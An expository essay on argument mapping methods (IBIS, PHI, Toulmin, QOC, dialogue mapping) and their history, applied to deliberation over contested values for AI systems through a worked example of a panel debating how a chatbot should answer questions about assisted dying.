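# Argument mapping for AI-assisted deliberation on contested values

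## Contested values, wicked problems and the idea of mapping a discussion

Argument mapping records a discussion as a diagram. One common form shows questions, proposed answers and reasons, with lines linking each reason to the answers it supports or opposes. Planners and designers began using the technique around 1970. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can now draw such diagrams from a transcript.

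The technique is relevant to AI because someone has to decide what values an AI system should follow, and many of those values are contested, meaning that even after careful thought people disagree about what they mean or how much they weigh against other values. For example, almost everyone wants an AI system to be both honest and kind, but people disagree about what it should say to a dying patient who has not asked how long they have left.

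### Deliberation and its neighbours

Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation as "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values and interests" in matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal so that it covers bad deliberation as well as good. A committee that discusses an issue, defers to its loudest member and chooses badly has still deliberated. *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, by McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, sets out formal rules for deliberation in a narrower sense, in which the participants are trying to agree on a course of action.

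Voting counts preferences as they stand. A count of 60 to 40 determines who wins but doesn't record why the 40 objected. Most democracies use both discussion and voting, at different stages. According to Bächtiger and colleagues, discussion before a vote helps citizens understand the issue, their own interests and those of others. It lets them agree where they can, and clarifies the question they will vote on where they can't.

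In *Explicating Social Action*, Eriksen (2009) discusses the political theorist Jon Elster's view that bargaining rests on threats and promises that the parties can carry out away from the table. The outcome therefore depends on each side's resources. A strike threat can raise wages whether or not the wage claim is fair. Someone who argues, by contrast, claims that something is true or right, and listeners can accept or reject the claim on its merits. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* uses the decision to go to war as a test case and observes that no one seriously suggested settling it by logrolling, the trading of votes.

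In practice the two are hard to tell apart, as Eriksen concedes, because people often state an interest they want to protect as a principle. A diagram of the discussion has the same difficulty, since it records the reason a speaker gave, which may not be their actual motive.

Debate and deliberation both consist of arguments, but their participants have different aims. According to SUNY Geneseo's teaching guide *Contrast to Debate*, debaters look for weaknesses in the other side's position, while deliberators look for its strengths. *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* summarises the philosopher Douglas Walton's classification of dialogues, which treats debate as a mixture of persuasion and quarrel.

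Early theorists of deliberation, especially Jürgen Habermas, stressed consensus as its goal. Bächtiger and colleagues report that where interests or values truly conflict, many theorists now ask only that deliberation clarify the conflict and make a fair compromise possible. This matters for judging a mapping tool, because a group can end a session as divided as it began and still have gained something, such as a shared view of which considerations matter (political theorists call this meta-consensus).

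Theorists have also come to count testimony, storytelling and expressions of emotion as reasons, partly because people with less formal education and members of marginalised groups may find these forms easier to use. It is less clear where a story fits in a diagram of claims and reasons.

### Wicked problems

In 1973, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber published an article on why the methods of science and engineering kept failing in social policy. They called social policy problems "wicked", meaning resistant to solution, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as an equation or a chess puzzle. A tame problem may be very hard, but everyone can agree on what it is and recognise a solution.

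Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. The one that most shaped argument mapping is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. For example, a city might describe homelessness as a shortage of housing, which calls for building homes, or as a failure of psychiatric care, which calls for hiring clinicians. Each description largely determines the remedy, so the parties cannot agree on the problem first and must argue about it and the solutions at the same time.

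A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. A chess player knows when the king is in checkmate, but planners stop when they run out of money, time or patience, and they could always have done more.

Finally, solutions to wicked problems are better or worse, rather than true or false. Two informed people can agree on every measurement of a housing scheme and still reach opposite verdicts because they care about different things. No further measurement would show that one of them is mistaken. But not all verdicts are equally good, because people can give reasons for them and some reasons are poor.

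Rittel's practical response was the issue-based information system (IBIS), which he conceived in 1968 and which records a discussion as issues, positions and arguments. Using the issue as the basic unit follows from his view of the problems. If the parties disagree about what the question is, a record of only their answers leaves out that disagreement.

### Facts, predictions and values

People who disagree about a policy may disagree about what is now the case, about what the policy would do, or about what is worth having. The minimum wage can supply an example of each:

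- **Fact:** how many workers in a city earn the minimum wage today.
- **Prediction:** whether employers will cut jobs if the minimum rises.
- **Value:** whether higher pay for many workers is worth the loss of some jobs.

*The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis* (Robert and Zeckhauser, 2011) groups facts and predictions together as questions about how the world works, and divides disagreements about them into three kinds. Analysts may differ over how much of the world to consider (scope), what mechanisms drive it (model), or the numbers in the model (estimate). Economists who argue about the minimum wage often share a model but differ over an estimate, such as how strongly the supply of labour responds to pay. They could also widen the scope to include the minimum wage's effect on the prospects of people who have not yet started work.

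Disagreements about values also divide into questions of who counts, what counts and how much it counts. The American health insurance debate of 2009 and 2010 included all three. Legislators disagreed about whether outcomes for immigrants without legal status should count, and whether the size of the public sector mattered at all. They also disagreed about how to weigh higher premiums for the young and healthy against wider coverage for the uninsured.

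It helps to separate these sources because they call for different remedies. Parties who differ over how the world works can agree to investigate further. A difference over values may allow a compromise, but no study will resolve it. Robert and Zeckhauser add that when nobody knows which kind of disagreement they face, people who suspect that their opponents hold hostile values share information less freely, so two sides with the same values can remain divided over a point of fact. Some confusion is deliberate, because values are hard to change and an advocate therefore has a motive to present a difference of values as a difference over data.

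A map can help by giving each question its own place. Sorting statements under those questions still takes judgement, because ordinary speech mixes different kinds of claim. For example, "This scheme will ruin the neighbourhood" is partly a prediction and partly a value judgement, and whoever draws the map must decide whether to split it.

### Choosing values for an AI system

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it calculates the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by having the program predict the next fragment across an enormous body of writing and correcting the numbers after each error. They then train the model further so that it answers questions and declines some requests. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues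 (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, found this two-stage scheme already dominant in research published up to January 2023. In the second stage, people may compare answers so that training favours the ones they prefer, or developers may write a set of principles, called a constitution, and use it to generate feedback for training.

Values enter most visibly in that second stage, because somebody has to judge which answer is better. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that designers can build a richer set of values into an AI system than into simpler artefacts. A system that talks about medicine, religion and divorce carries many more value judgements than a speed bump, which carries roughly one.

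The task of aligning an AI system has no definitive formulation. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things a system might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These easily conflict. If a user who is trying to give up gambling asks for tonight's odds, answering would follow the instruction but might not serve the user's interests. Even a narrow repair involves a choice of this kind. Großmann describes researchers who wanted to remove gender stereotypes from the numerical form in which software stores word meanings. They removed the association of "receptionist" with "female" but kept that of "queen" with "female", so they had to judge which associations were harmful and which were part of the meaning. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value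 Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that we can recognise that such choices involve values and still have no method for deciding which values ought to guide the system.

Value alignment also has no stopping rule. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, describes the work as iterative because human values compete with one another and change. Großmann adds that AI systems may cause some of the change. If millions of people grow used to AI systems acting on their behalf, they may come to accept more of it, and they will then judge later systems by the new standard. He calls this "performative target shift".

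Some answers to questions about contested values are better than others. A survey can establish what most users want from an AI system, but showing that the system ought to provide it takes a further argument. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes three obstacles to any fixed list of values: this gap between description and prescription, the plurality of values, and situations that the list's writers did not foresee. Adding up preferences does not remove the difficulty. Großmann cites work by Peter Eckersley, who used impossibility results from voting theory to show that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement.

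The comparison with wicked problems has limits. Leech and colleagues asked whether ten hard problems in AI, including aligning a system's goals with human goals, are wicked in the sense of being unsolvable, and concluded that there is hope of partly solving more precisely stated versions of them. Many disagreements over an AI system's values also turn out to be partly about facts. If a group cannot agree on whether a chatbot should suggest diagnoses, its members may differ over how often the chatbot is wrong now, or over whether people who get no answer will see a doctor or do nothing. Only the disagreement that remains after those questions are settled is about values, perhaps about how to weigh a person's freedom to take risks against the harm that may follow.

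A larger weakness is that written rules for an AI system are easier to reverse than the plans Rittel and Webber had in mind. They held that every attempt at a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation", because planners cannot learn by trial and error. A city that builds a motorway through a district, for example, cannot restore the district afterwards. Developers of an AI system can change a sentence in a rule, retrain the model, and compare the old and new versions' answers to the same thousand questions before release. *The Specification Trap* accordingly attributes the problem to specifications that are closed to revision, rather than to specification itself.

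This difference favours methods that keep a record of reasons, since people who revise a rule need to know why their predecessors wrote it. But it applies more to the text of the rule than to its effects. If Großmann is right that a system in wide use can shift the norms of the people who use it, then restoring the old wording will not restore the old norms. The effects of a rule that has governed a popular system for several years may therefore be hard to undo, like those of the motorway.

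### From a fair process to a map

One response is to look for a fair way of choosing values rather than for the correct values. Großmann attributes this proposal to Gabriel and Geoff Keeling and finds it more plausible than assuming a single correct value system. But he objects that it shifts the problem, since people must now agree on what makes a process fair. The objection is sound, but the proposal may still be worth adopting, because groups have long experience of designing procedures and can inspect a procedure in a way that they cannot inspect "human values".

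Deliberation is an obvious candidate for part of such a procedure, but while twelve people can talk in a room, larger groups are harder to accommodate. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) considers written discussions among tens of thousands of people, where each participant sees only a small part of what the others have said and human moderators cannot manage the whole. Software then has to repeatedly collect ideas, collect people's attitudes to those ideas, and present the state of the discussion back to everyone. Grossi compares the software's role to that of the rules of order in a parliament. He also identifies a drawback that applies directly to mapping. If a platform requires contributions in a set form, such as premise and conclusion, analysis becomes easier, but participants may be unable to say what they mean.

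Does mapping a discussion help a group deliberate about values, or does it mainly produce tidy records of disputes that go on as before? And what changes when an AI system does the mapping? Whoever draws a map decides what counts as a separate issue, which remarks make the same point and how to word them. A human facilitator, who guides the discussion without being a party to it, may draw the map in front of twelve people who can object to the wording on the spot, but when a program condenses thousands of comments, most contributors will never compare the map with what they wrote.

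## How an issue map and an argument map are built

An issue map, a diagram of a discussion in IBIS form, starts from a question. An argument map in the strict sense starts from a single claim and shows the premises offered for it. Values appear in both, though the people who hold them sometimes have not noticed them there.

### Kunz and Rittel's scheme

Kunz and Rittel's *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970) presented IBIS as a way to support planning and political decisions. Its abstract, reproduced on the CogNexus Institute's website, lists six elements: topics, issues, questions of fact, positions, arguments and model problems.

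An IBIS issue map consists mainly of issues, positions and arguments. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) defines an issue as a question people deliberate about, a position as a proposed answer, and an argument as a statement for or against an answer. An issue can have several positions, including mutually exclusive ones. The group resolves the issue by deciding which positions to accept and which to reject. Because IBIS is a method rather than a computer program, a group can use it with pen and paper.

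Kunz and Rittel also linked issues to one another, with labels such as "more general than", "similar to" and "replaces". Stumpf (1997), in *Argumentation-based Design Rationale*, describes a later version with nine kinds of link, which restrict what can connect to what:

- A position *responds to* an issue.
- An argument *supports* or *objects to* a position.
- An issue *questions* another item on the map, or *is suggested by* it.
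- An item *generalises* or *specialises* another of the same type.
- A new issue *replaces* an old one.
- A link marked *other* covers anything else.

Under these rules, an argument cannot support or object to another argument. Someone who wants to dispute a reason, rather than the answer it supports, must raise a new issue.

### A map of one short discussion

Suppose three people, Ruth, Piotr and Hannah, are advising a company on how its chatbot should behave. The chair asks, "Should an AI system give its own view when asked about assisted dying?" (Assisted dying means helping a terminally ill person to end their life.) A fourth person draws the map and writes the chair's question at the top as the first issue.

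Ruth thinks the system should say what it thinks, because it deceives the person who asked if it leans one way and keeps quiet about it. Her remark contains both an answer and a reason, so the mapper enters the position "Give a view" and places a supporting argument from honesty beneath it.

Piotr thinks the system should only lay out the main views. He says that the choice belongs to the patient, and that the system talks to millions of people, who would all get the same nudge. The mapper enters his view as a second position and splits his reasoning into two points. The point about the patient's choice goes in as support for Piotr's position. The point about millions of people could go there too, but the mapper enters it as an objection to Ruth's position. Either placement is allowed, but the first makes Piotr's position look well supported, while the second makes Ruth's look contested.

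Hannah wants the system to decline and suggest talking to a doctor or a chaplain. She says that somebody has to choose which views count as the main ones, and that this choice nudges people too, whereas a system that declines nudges nobody. This adds a third position, an argument for it and an objection to Piotr's position. Ruth replies that a patient who gets no answer has less to base their decision on.

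Piotr then returns to Ruth's first reason and asks how the system can hide a view if it doesn't have one. He is disputing an argument, so the mapper writes a second issue and links it to that argument. The map now looks like this:

- **Issue 1:** Should an AI system give its own view when asked about assisted dying?
  - **Position:** Give a view.
    - *Supports:* Hiding a view would be dishonest.
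      - **Issue 2** (questions this argument): Does an AI system have views of its own?
    - *Objects to:* Millions of people would get the same nudge.
  - **Position:** Lay out the main views.
    - *Supports:* The choice belongs to the patient.
    - *Objects to:* Choosing which views to include also nudges people.
  - **Position:** Decline.
    - *Supports:* A system that declines nudges nobody.
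    - *Objects to:* The patient has less to go on.

Issue 2 can now collect positions and arguments of its own, and any of those arguments can raise a further issue.

The map's six arguments are all of the same type, although they make different kinds of claim. "The choice belongs to the patient" is a value judgement. "Millions of people would get the same nudge" is a prediction, and it counts against giving a view only if such a nudge would be bad, which Piotr never said. Kunz and Rittel's list has a separate entry for questions of fact, so the mapper could record "How much does a chatbot's stated view change people's minds?" as one and send it to someone who can find out. The summaries by Fischer and colleagues and by Stumpf leave that entry out.

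The map also has no link to show that the answer to one issue affects the answer to another. It shows that Issue 2 arose from Ruth's honesty argument, but not that this argument fails, and her position loses its only support, if the group decides that an AI system has no views of its own. Fischer and colleagues regard this as a basic fault of IBIS. One of them, Raymond McCall, had developed a variant called Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), which replaces the old links between issues with a single relation. Issue A *serves* issue B if resolving A influences how people resolve B, and A is a *subissue* of B if it serves B and somebody raised B first. Issue 2 is therefore a subissue of Issue 1.

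PHI also includes questions that nobody debates. For example, a user can look up whether assisted dying is legal where they live, but the answer may affect what the system should say. Fischer and colleagues complain that IBIS ignores such questions. Their complaint seems to conflict with Kunz and Rittel's own list, which includes questions of fact, but it does apply to the simpler scheme of issues, positions and arguments.

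### The same reason as an argument map

Long before Rittel, the logician Richard Whately suggested in an 1826 textbook that students set out an argument as a tree. Martin Davies, Ashley Barnett and Tim van Gelder describe the modern conventions in their chapter of Blair's *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021). The main conclusion, or contention, goes at the top, with the reasons below it. Each reason consists of one or more premises that work together. Each premise has its own box because it needs its own justification, and an objection can attach to any premise.

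Each box must hold one complete statement that a reader could accept or reject. Questions and commands are excluded, so the chair's question cannot appear, and neither can "Decline", which is an instruction. To redraw Piotr's point about influence, the mapper first has to turn it into an argument for a claim:

- **Contention:** An AI system should not give its own view on assisted dying.
  - **Premise:** If it did, it would influence millions of people.

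Reasoning Lab, which publishes tutorials on argument mapping, observes that most everyday arguments leave a premise unstated. Its *2.10 Summary* lists rules for finding the missing premise. Under the Rabbit Rule, every significant word or idea in the contention must also appear in a premise. Reasoning Lab's *Rabbit Rule* explains that the name comes from the conjuror's hat, because a rabbit can come out only if someone has put it in. Under the Holding Hands Rule, every significant idea that appears in a premise but not in the contention must also appear in another premise.

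The University of Melbourne's *Workshop 2 Slides* (2023) apply the Rabbit Rule to the argument that schools should ban uniforms because they are expensive. "Ban" appears only in the contention, so the argument also needs the premise that we should ban expensive things, which few people would accept once they saw it written down.

In Piotr's argument the unmatched idea in the contention is "should not", and the unmatched idea in the premise is "influence millions of people". A premise that supplies both would be:

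- **Unstated premise:** No speaker should give a view on assisted dying if doing so would influence millions of people.

This is a value judgement, and the others can now test it. Hannah might point out that a bishop who preaches against assisted dying on television also reaches millions, and that Piotr would presumably let the bishop speak. If he agrees, the premise is too broad and he needs a narrower one. He might say that no speaker should give a view if millions of people would hear it in private, where nobody can answer back. Or he might say that no company should use its product to shift opinion on a question voters haven't settled. The first premise reflects a worry about losing open debate, and the second a worry about corporate power. Only the second would let a publicly owned system give its view.

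The rules do not determine which of the two to choose. Reasoning Lab acknowledges that the Rabbit Rule gives strong clues to a missing premise but does not determine it. The mapper's choice also affects how good the argument looks. According to the textbook chapter *The Problem of Missing Premises*, analysts who readily add premises but hesitate to add unstated conclusions find few fallacies in ordinary argument, while those with the opposite habits find many. When values are in dispute, a mapper who fills the gap without asking Piotr may also attribute to him a value he does not hold.

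The strict form does make it easier to see which part of an argument an objection affects. If Piotr gives up the premise about influence, the reason that depends on it no longer supports the contention, but a separate reason based on the patient's right to choose is unaffected. Davies and his co-authors add that an argument map can stop students from treating bad reasons for a conclusion as evidence against it. One conclusive reason is enough to establish a conclusion, even if five others offered for it are poor.

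### Toulmin's model

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought that premise and conclusion were too few categories. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) he distinguished six elements. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains them with Toulmin's own example. The *claim* is that Harry is a British subject. The *data* supporting it are that he was born in Bermuda. The *warrant* is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, that people born in Bermuda are usually British subjects. Since the rule holds only usually, the claim needs a *qualifier* such as "presumably". The *backing* for the rule is the law on nationality. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the rule does not apply, for instance if both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

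Piotr's argument can take the same form:

- **Claim:** An AI system should not give its own view on assisted dying.
- **Data:** Its view would influence millions of people.
- **Warrant:** A speaker with that much influence should generally stay neutral on such questions.
- **Qualifier:** Presumably.
- **Rebuttal:** Unless people regularly hear opposing views from other systems.
- **Backing:** The reasons for asking broadcasters to be impartial, perhaps.

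The warrant resembles the unstated premise, but Toulmin described warrants as "inference-licences", meaning that they permit a step from data to claim rather than adding another piece of information. One counterexample, such as Hannah's bishop, refutes a premise about every speaker. A warrant that holds *generally* survives it, and the group can discuss whether bishops are an exception and why. This suits moral rules, which often have exceptions. Toulmin cites the philosopher W. D. Ross, who emphasised this point. The drawback is that a person can protect almost any warrant by adding an exception whenever someone finds a problem.

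People can also disagree about backing. Toulmin held that backing differs from field to field. A system of classification backs the rule that whales are mammals, statutes back the rule about Bermuda, and statistics back the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. It is much less clear what backs a rule about neutrality on assisted dying. Piotr might appeal to democratic fairness and Hannah to religious teaching. They could then accept the same warrant but reject each other's backing for it, which would matter once a case came up where the two backings led to different conclusions.

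Toulmin's layout covers one argument at a time. Stumpf considers it less useful for discussions where many arguments interact and change. It also has no place for the two positions that Piotr's claim leaves open.

### Questions, options and criteria

Questions-Options-Criteria (QOC) is a notation that Allan MacLean and colleagues published in 1991 for people designing software and other products. AcaWiki's *Questions, Options, and Criteria* summarises it. Questions and options correspond roughly to issues and positions, and criteria are the grounds for choosing between options. A line between an option and a criterion records an assessment. The line is solid if the option does well on the criterion and dashed if it does badly.

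In IBIS, Stumpf points out, a criterion is present only implicitly, inside the wording of an argument. QOC gives it a place of its own. The panel's discussion contains at least three criteria, and a grid shows the same information as the lines would:

| Option | Honest about any leaning | Leaves the choice to the patient | Avoids nudging millions the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a view | Good | Not discussed | Bad |
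| Lay out the main views | Not discussed | Good | Disputed |
| Decline | Not discussed | Bad | Good |

Three of the nine cells are empty. For example, nobody asked whether declining is honest, and nothing in the issue map indicated that anyone should. This fits Stumpf's judgement that QOC encourages people to compare the alternatives, while IBIS encourages them to pursue one line in depth.

The grid also does not show who said what or in which order, and "Disputed" does not show the reason for the dispute unless someone attaches the arguments separately. MacLean and colleagues saw QOC as a condensed IBIS record that people make after reflection. A group could therefore draw the issue map during the meeting and the grid afterwards, when it knows better what it cares about.

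Criteria can also emerge after the decision. Stumpf tests the notations on a beach house that the computer scientist Fred Brooks began building in 1974. Brooks kept notes on his reasons. He chose casement windows, which swing outwards on hinges, to catch the sea breeze. Salt spray then corroded their steel mechanisms, and low maintenance, which he had treated as minor, became a main criterion. QOC has an obvious place for the new criterion, but someone must reassess every option against it, and Stumpf reports case studies in which designers using QOC did not.

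When a company writes values for an AI system, honesty matters in many questions besides this one. In QOC, people normally attach criteria to one question at a time, and Stumpf finds it hard to follow the same criterion across a large set of questions. An alternative, Decision Representation Language, applies the same goals to every question. However, it has only positive links, so a missing link could mean either that an option does nothing for a goal or that it damages the goal.

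Pro-and-con trees are simpler than any of these. A tree has a single thesis at the top and reasons for and against it below, and each reason can have its own pros and cons. Piotr could put his doubt about whether the system has views directly under Ruth's argument, without raising a new issue. But under the thesis "An AI system should give its own view on assisted dying", Piotr and Hannah would both be on the con side, although they want the system to do different things. A pro or con is also usually a single sentence, so the value that connects it to the thesis tends to stay unstated, as in IBIS.

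### Where a value can sit

Piotr's concern about influence could appear in four places, with different consequences:

| Form | How it appears | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Argument (IBIS, pro-and-con tree) | "Millions of people would get the same nudge." | Why that would be bad |
| Criterion (QOC) | "Avoids nudging millions the same way" | Who holds the value, and whether others accept it |
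| Unstated premise or warrant (argument map, Toulmin) | "A speaker with that much influence should generally stay neutral." | The other options |
| New issue (IBIS, PHI) | "How much should one system influence moral opinion?" | In IBIS, how the answer would affect the original question |

The form in which a value is recorded also affects how easily participants can dispute it. They can reject a premise by saying that it is false. To reject a criterion, they have to propose deleting its column, which they may be reluctant to do once the grid is half full. Turning a value into an issue gives it the most scrutiny, because the map then has room for rival answers. It also takes the most time, and a group that did it for every argument would have no time left to discuss assisted dying itself.

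### Hard cases

Suppose Hannah says that the chair has asked the wrong question, and that what matters is why people with a terminal illness are asking a chatbot instead of a person. IBIS handles this better than the other notations because a new issue can question or replace an old one. But a "replaces" link implies that the group has moved on, so if Piotr and Ruth still want an answer to the original question, the mapper should keep both issues. In PHI, every issue falls under one root issue that represents the whole project. Someone who rejects the root has to put the objection beneath it, which gives an advantage to whoever wrote the root. In a strict argument map, Hannah would have to restate her challenge as a claim, such as "The chatbot's wording matters less than patients' isolation", and this would be a contention for a different map.

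A personal story is harder to place. Ruth might say that her father, near the end of his life, asked his doctor what she would do, and that her answer helped him decide. An IBIS mapper would probably enter "Some patients find another person's view helpful" in support of giving a view. This is accurate but leaves out that Ruth was there, which is part of why the others listened. An argument map would need a further premise, that an AI system's view would help in the way a doctor's does. Ruth may not believe that, and may have told the story to show that her father did not want to be left alone with the decision. In QOC, that would be a fourth criterion, on which declining to give a view might do badly. The version of IBIS that Stumpf describes also has a node type called "other" for material that fits nowhere else. A mapper could use one to keep the story whole and link it to whatever the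 group thinks it shows.

A participant may also hold a value they will not trade off against others. Suppose Hannah believes no machine should ever advise anyone about ending a life, whatever the benefits. An issue map shows this as one argument among several, in a box the same size as the rest. In QOC it becomes a criterion, and the grid encourages people to offset a bad mark on it with good marks elsewhere, which she refuses to do. Toulmin's qualifier can record her position more accurately. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) lists "necessarily" as a qualifier, alongside "generally" and "presumably", so the mapper can write her warrant without exceptions.

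That records how firmly Hannah holds the value, but the panel still has to decide what to do about it, whatever notation it uses. The 55-foot width of the plot for Brooks's house was a fixed limit. If the panel treated Hannah's conviction as a fixed limit too, and struck out every option that conflicted with it, she would have a veto over people who do not share it. If the panel treated it as one consideration to weigh, it would already have rejected her claim that the value cannot be weighed.

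Finally, two people can use the same word to mean different things. Piotr and Ruth might both appeal to autonomy. Piotr means that patients should make up their own minds without pressure, which favours laying out the main views. Ruth means that patients should get the answer they asked for, which favours giving a view. On an issue map, the word would appear in support of two rival positions, and an alert mapper could raise "What does respecting a patient's autonomy require here?" as a new issue. A QOC grid with a single "Autonomy" column is more misleading, because Piotr and Ruth would mark the same cell differently and might think they disagreed about what patients are like. The Rabbit Rule does not help much, because an argument can satisfy it even when a word means one thing in a premise and another in the contention.

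In *Rittel*, Stahl describes an easier case, in which a team is designing a moon base for four astronauts who will stay 45 days. Its members agree that privacy matters. They first take it to mean screening people from view, then add protection from the noise of toilets and snoring neighbours. A medical specialist adds that an injured astronaut would need to recover in peace. Each meaning adds a requirement, and a good design might meet all of them. Piotr's and Ruth's meanings of autonomy, however, favour different replies to the same patient, so a map that merged them under one label would omit the disagreement the panel most needed to discuss. The mapper also has to notice that disagreement, which is difficult when two people use the same word and sound as though they agree.

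## What happened when people used issue maps in planning, design and online debate

When Kunz and Rittel described IBIS in 1970, people were already using three paper versions of it, two in government agencies and one at a university. IBIS began as a planning tool, but much of the published experience since then comes from software design and may not apply to a group arguing about values.

People who kept an IBIS on paper had to update the cross-references by hand. As computers became cheaper, software took over some of this work. By 1983 Raymond McCall and colleagues had put a version of PHI, his variant of IBIS, into MIKROPLIS, a personal-computer program for planners, designers and scientists. Other programs followed later in the decade.

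The evidence on issue maps at work is mostly user reports and developers' case studies, as the developers themselves acknowledge. The case studies give more detail than the user reports, but developers naturally want their program to succeed. Classroom trials of argument maps have compared similar groups doing the same task with and without a map, but they measure students' reasoning. In *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) look back on more than fifteen years of use. They maintain that people can learn the method and make maps their colleagues value, but add that the evidence for this all comes from the field and is "often anecdotal".

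### gIBIS and the trial at NCR

In the late 1980s Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman built gIBIS ("graphical IBIS"), which displayed a discussion as a coloured network of linked items. Several colleagues could add to the same network from their own machines. It was an early hypertext system, so readers could follow links between pieces of text as they do on the web today. Conklin and Begeman presented gIBIS as a tool for policy discussion, but they had adapted IBIS for software engineers.

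Their early experiments suggested that the program suited the method, but that the method was "still incomplete". According to Stumpf, they also found that people often discussed and structured uncontroversial items more fully than the important ones they disagreed about.

That finding is a warning for anyone who maps a dispute over values. If the panel advising on assisted dying spent an hour on the wording of a disclaimer and ten minutes on whether a machine should speak about death at all, the finished map would have a dense branch under the disclaimer and three or four boxes under the question that split the panel. A reader who wasn't there could easily mistake the disclaimer for the main issue. Stumpf presents McCall's PHI as a remedy, because its stricter hierarchy concentrates effort on the issues a team must settle to complete its design. This depends on the team knowing which issues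 those are, and a group divided over values may disagree about that too.

The main industrial trial of these years took place at NCR, a manufacturer of computers and cash registers. Yakemovic and Conklin (1990) described it in *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System*. The project was technical, and the report is a developer's case study, since Conklin had helped to build gIBIS. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, including Conklin, later described the trial as a limited success. It encouraged them to think they could overcome the extra work that mapping requires.

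A 1994 survey by Buckingham Shum and Nick Hammond, however, found rather weak evidence that such programs were usable or useful, given the effort that had gone into building them. A later survey found a pattern of failure across many kinds of software whose designers had assumed users would be willing to structure their own information. Many researchers moved on to other problems.

### Ten years at Southern California Edison

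In the early 1990s, Conklin and his colleagues launched QuestMap, a commercial program for making IBIS diagrams and sharing them across an office. Its longest known use was at Southern California Edison, an electricity company. According to the CogNexus Institute, which Conklin founded, a group of about 50 people in the company's Environmental Affairs division used QuestMap continuously for ten years.

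In his case study, Conklin asks why the program lasted there. Some of its features were powerful but hard for newcomers to master, and he notes that such features often cause new software for group work to fail. Busy people kept using this difficult program for ten years, so they presumably found it useful. But an organisation can also keep a program because one manager likes it or because it holds years of records, and steady use does not show that the division made better decisions than it would have with ordinary minutes.

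Southern California Edison was also an exception. Buckingham Shum and colleagues mention only "a few isolated cases" of such sustained use, and QuestMap eventually disappeared from the market. Judging the method by this one company would therefore introduce survivorship bias.

### The facilitator's work, step by step

The developers concluded from these disappointments that the problem they had treated as one of software was largely one of skill. *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking* (2001), by Conklin, Selvin and colleagues, links the failure of so many of these programs to the difficulty of fostering "hypertext literacy" in ordinary workplaces. Buckingham Shum and colleagues add that early researchers experimented with small demonstrations and invested too little in teaching people to map.

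Conklin's answer was dialogue mapping, in which one trained facilitator draws the map on a shared display while everyone else talks. The facilitator repeats the same cycle of steps for each contribution. Suppose the assisted dying panel meets again, this time with a facilitator, and Piotr says, "You can't have it preaching at people, they'll just go along with it."

1. **Listen.** The facilitator works out which question Piotr is answering. Here it is the chair's original one, whether the system should give its own view.
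2. **Classify.** She separates the remark into its parts. "You can't have it preaching" rejects a position that is already on the map. "They'll just go along with it" is a reason, so it is an argument against that position.
3. **Write.** She types a short label, "People will defer to the system", and links it to "Give a view" as an objection.
4. **Check.** She points to the display and asks Piotr whether that is what he meant. He says that it isn't quite. Most people will ignore the system, but he is worried about the few who already feel that they are a burden on their families. She changes the label to "People who feel they are a burden may be swayed".

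The check changed the argument from a prediction about everybody, which a survey might have refuted, to a claim about a small group. How much that claim counts depends on how far the panel thinks the system should be designed around its most vulnerable users. If the facilitator had moved on after the third step, the map would have contained a claim that Piotr did not believe.

In a study of software designers learning to use QOC on paper, Buckingham Shum identified four mental tasks that beginners had to handle at once: separating ideas that a speaker had run together, deciding what type each one was, giving it a short but meaningful name, and linking it to the rest. In dialogue mapping, the facilitator does these tasks for everyone and has to do them at the speed of conversation.

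Groups can use the display lightly, perhaps reviewing it only when they are about to decide something, or they can let the map and the talk shape each other throughout. Buckingham Shum and colleagues report several effects when a skilled person does the mapping:

- The meeting slows down. Some people complain about this at first, but the developers consider it useful when it interrupts an unproductive exchange.
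- Challenges become less personal, because people direct them at an item on the display. In some meetings that looked likely to polarise, the map eased the tension by bringing out the different meanings that people attached to the same question.
- People come to want their points on the map. After a while they are noticeably unhappy if the facilitator leaves one out, because a point on the display is harder to ignore when the group decides.
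- The group can set a dispute aside. The facilitator opens a new map for it, records the argument there and then returns the group to its agenda.

These observations come from people who developed and practised the technique, and they describe meetings that went well. Some of the effects could also hinder a group discussing values. Opening a separate map for a dispute keeps the meeting moving, but a dispute about values may be what the group most needs to discuss. A cooler tone may also suit an argument about software better than one about dying, where people may want to know who is speaking and what that person has been through.

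The developers acknowledge that the technique gives one person a lot of influence. They call the dialogue mapper's role "potentially very powerful", in contrast to that of the lowly scribe who takes the minutes. In the example, the facilitator decided which question Piotr was answering before anyone saw a word on the display.

### Compendium

Albert Selvin and Maarten Sierhuis began developing Compendium in the mid-1990s at NYNEX, an American telephone company, building on Conklin's programs. Compendium uses the IBIS elements and adds others, such as notes, decisions and links to documents. The same item can appear in many maps, and correcting it in one map corrects it in all of them. This makes it easier to follow one criterion through many questions, which is difficult in QOC. A group could write down its understanding of honesty once and link it to every issue where honesty matters.

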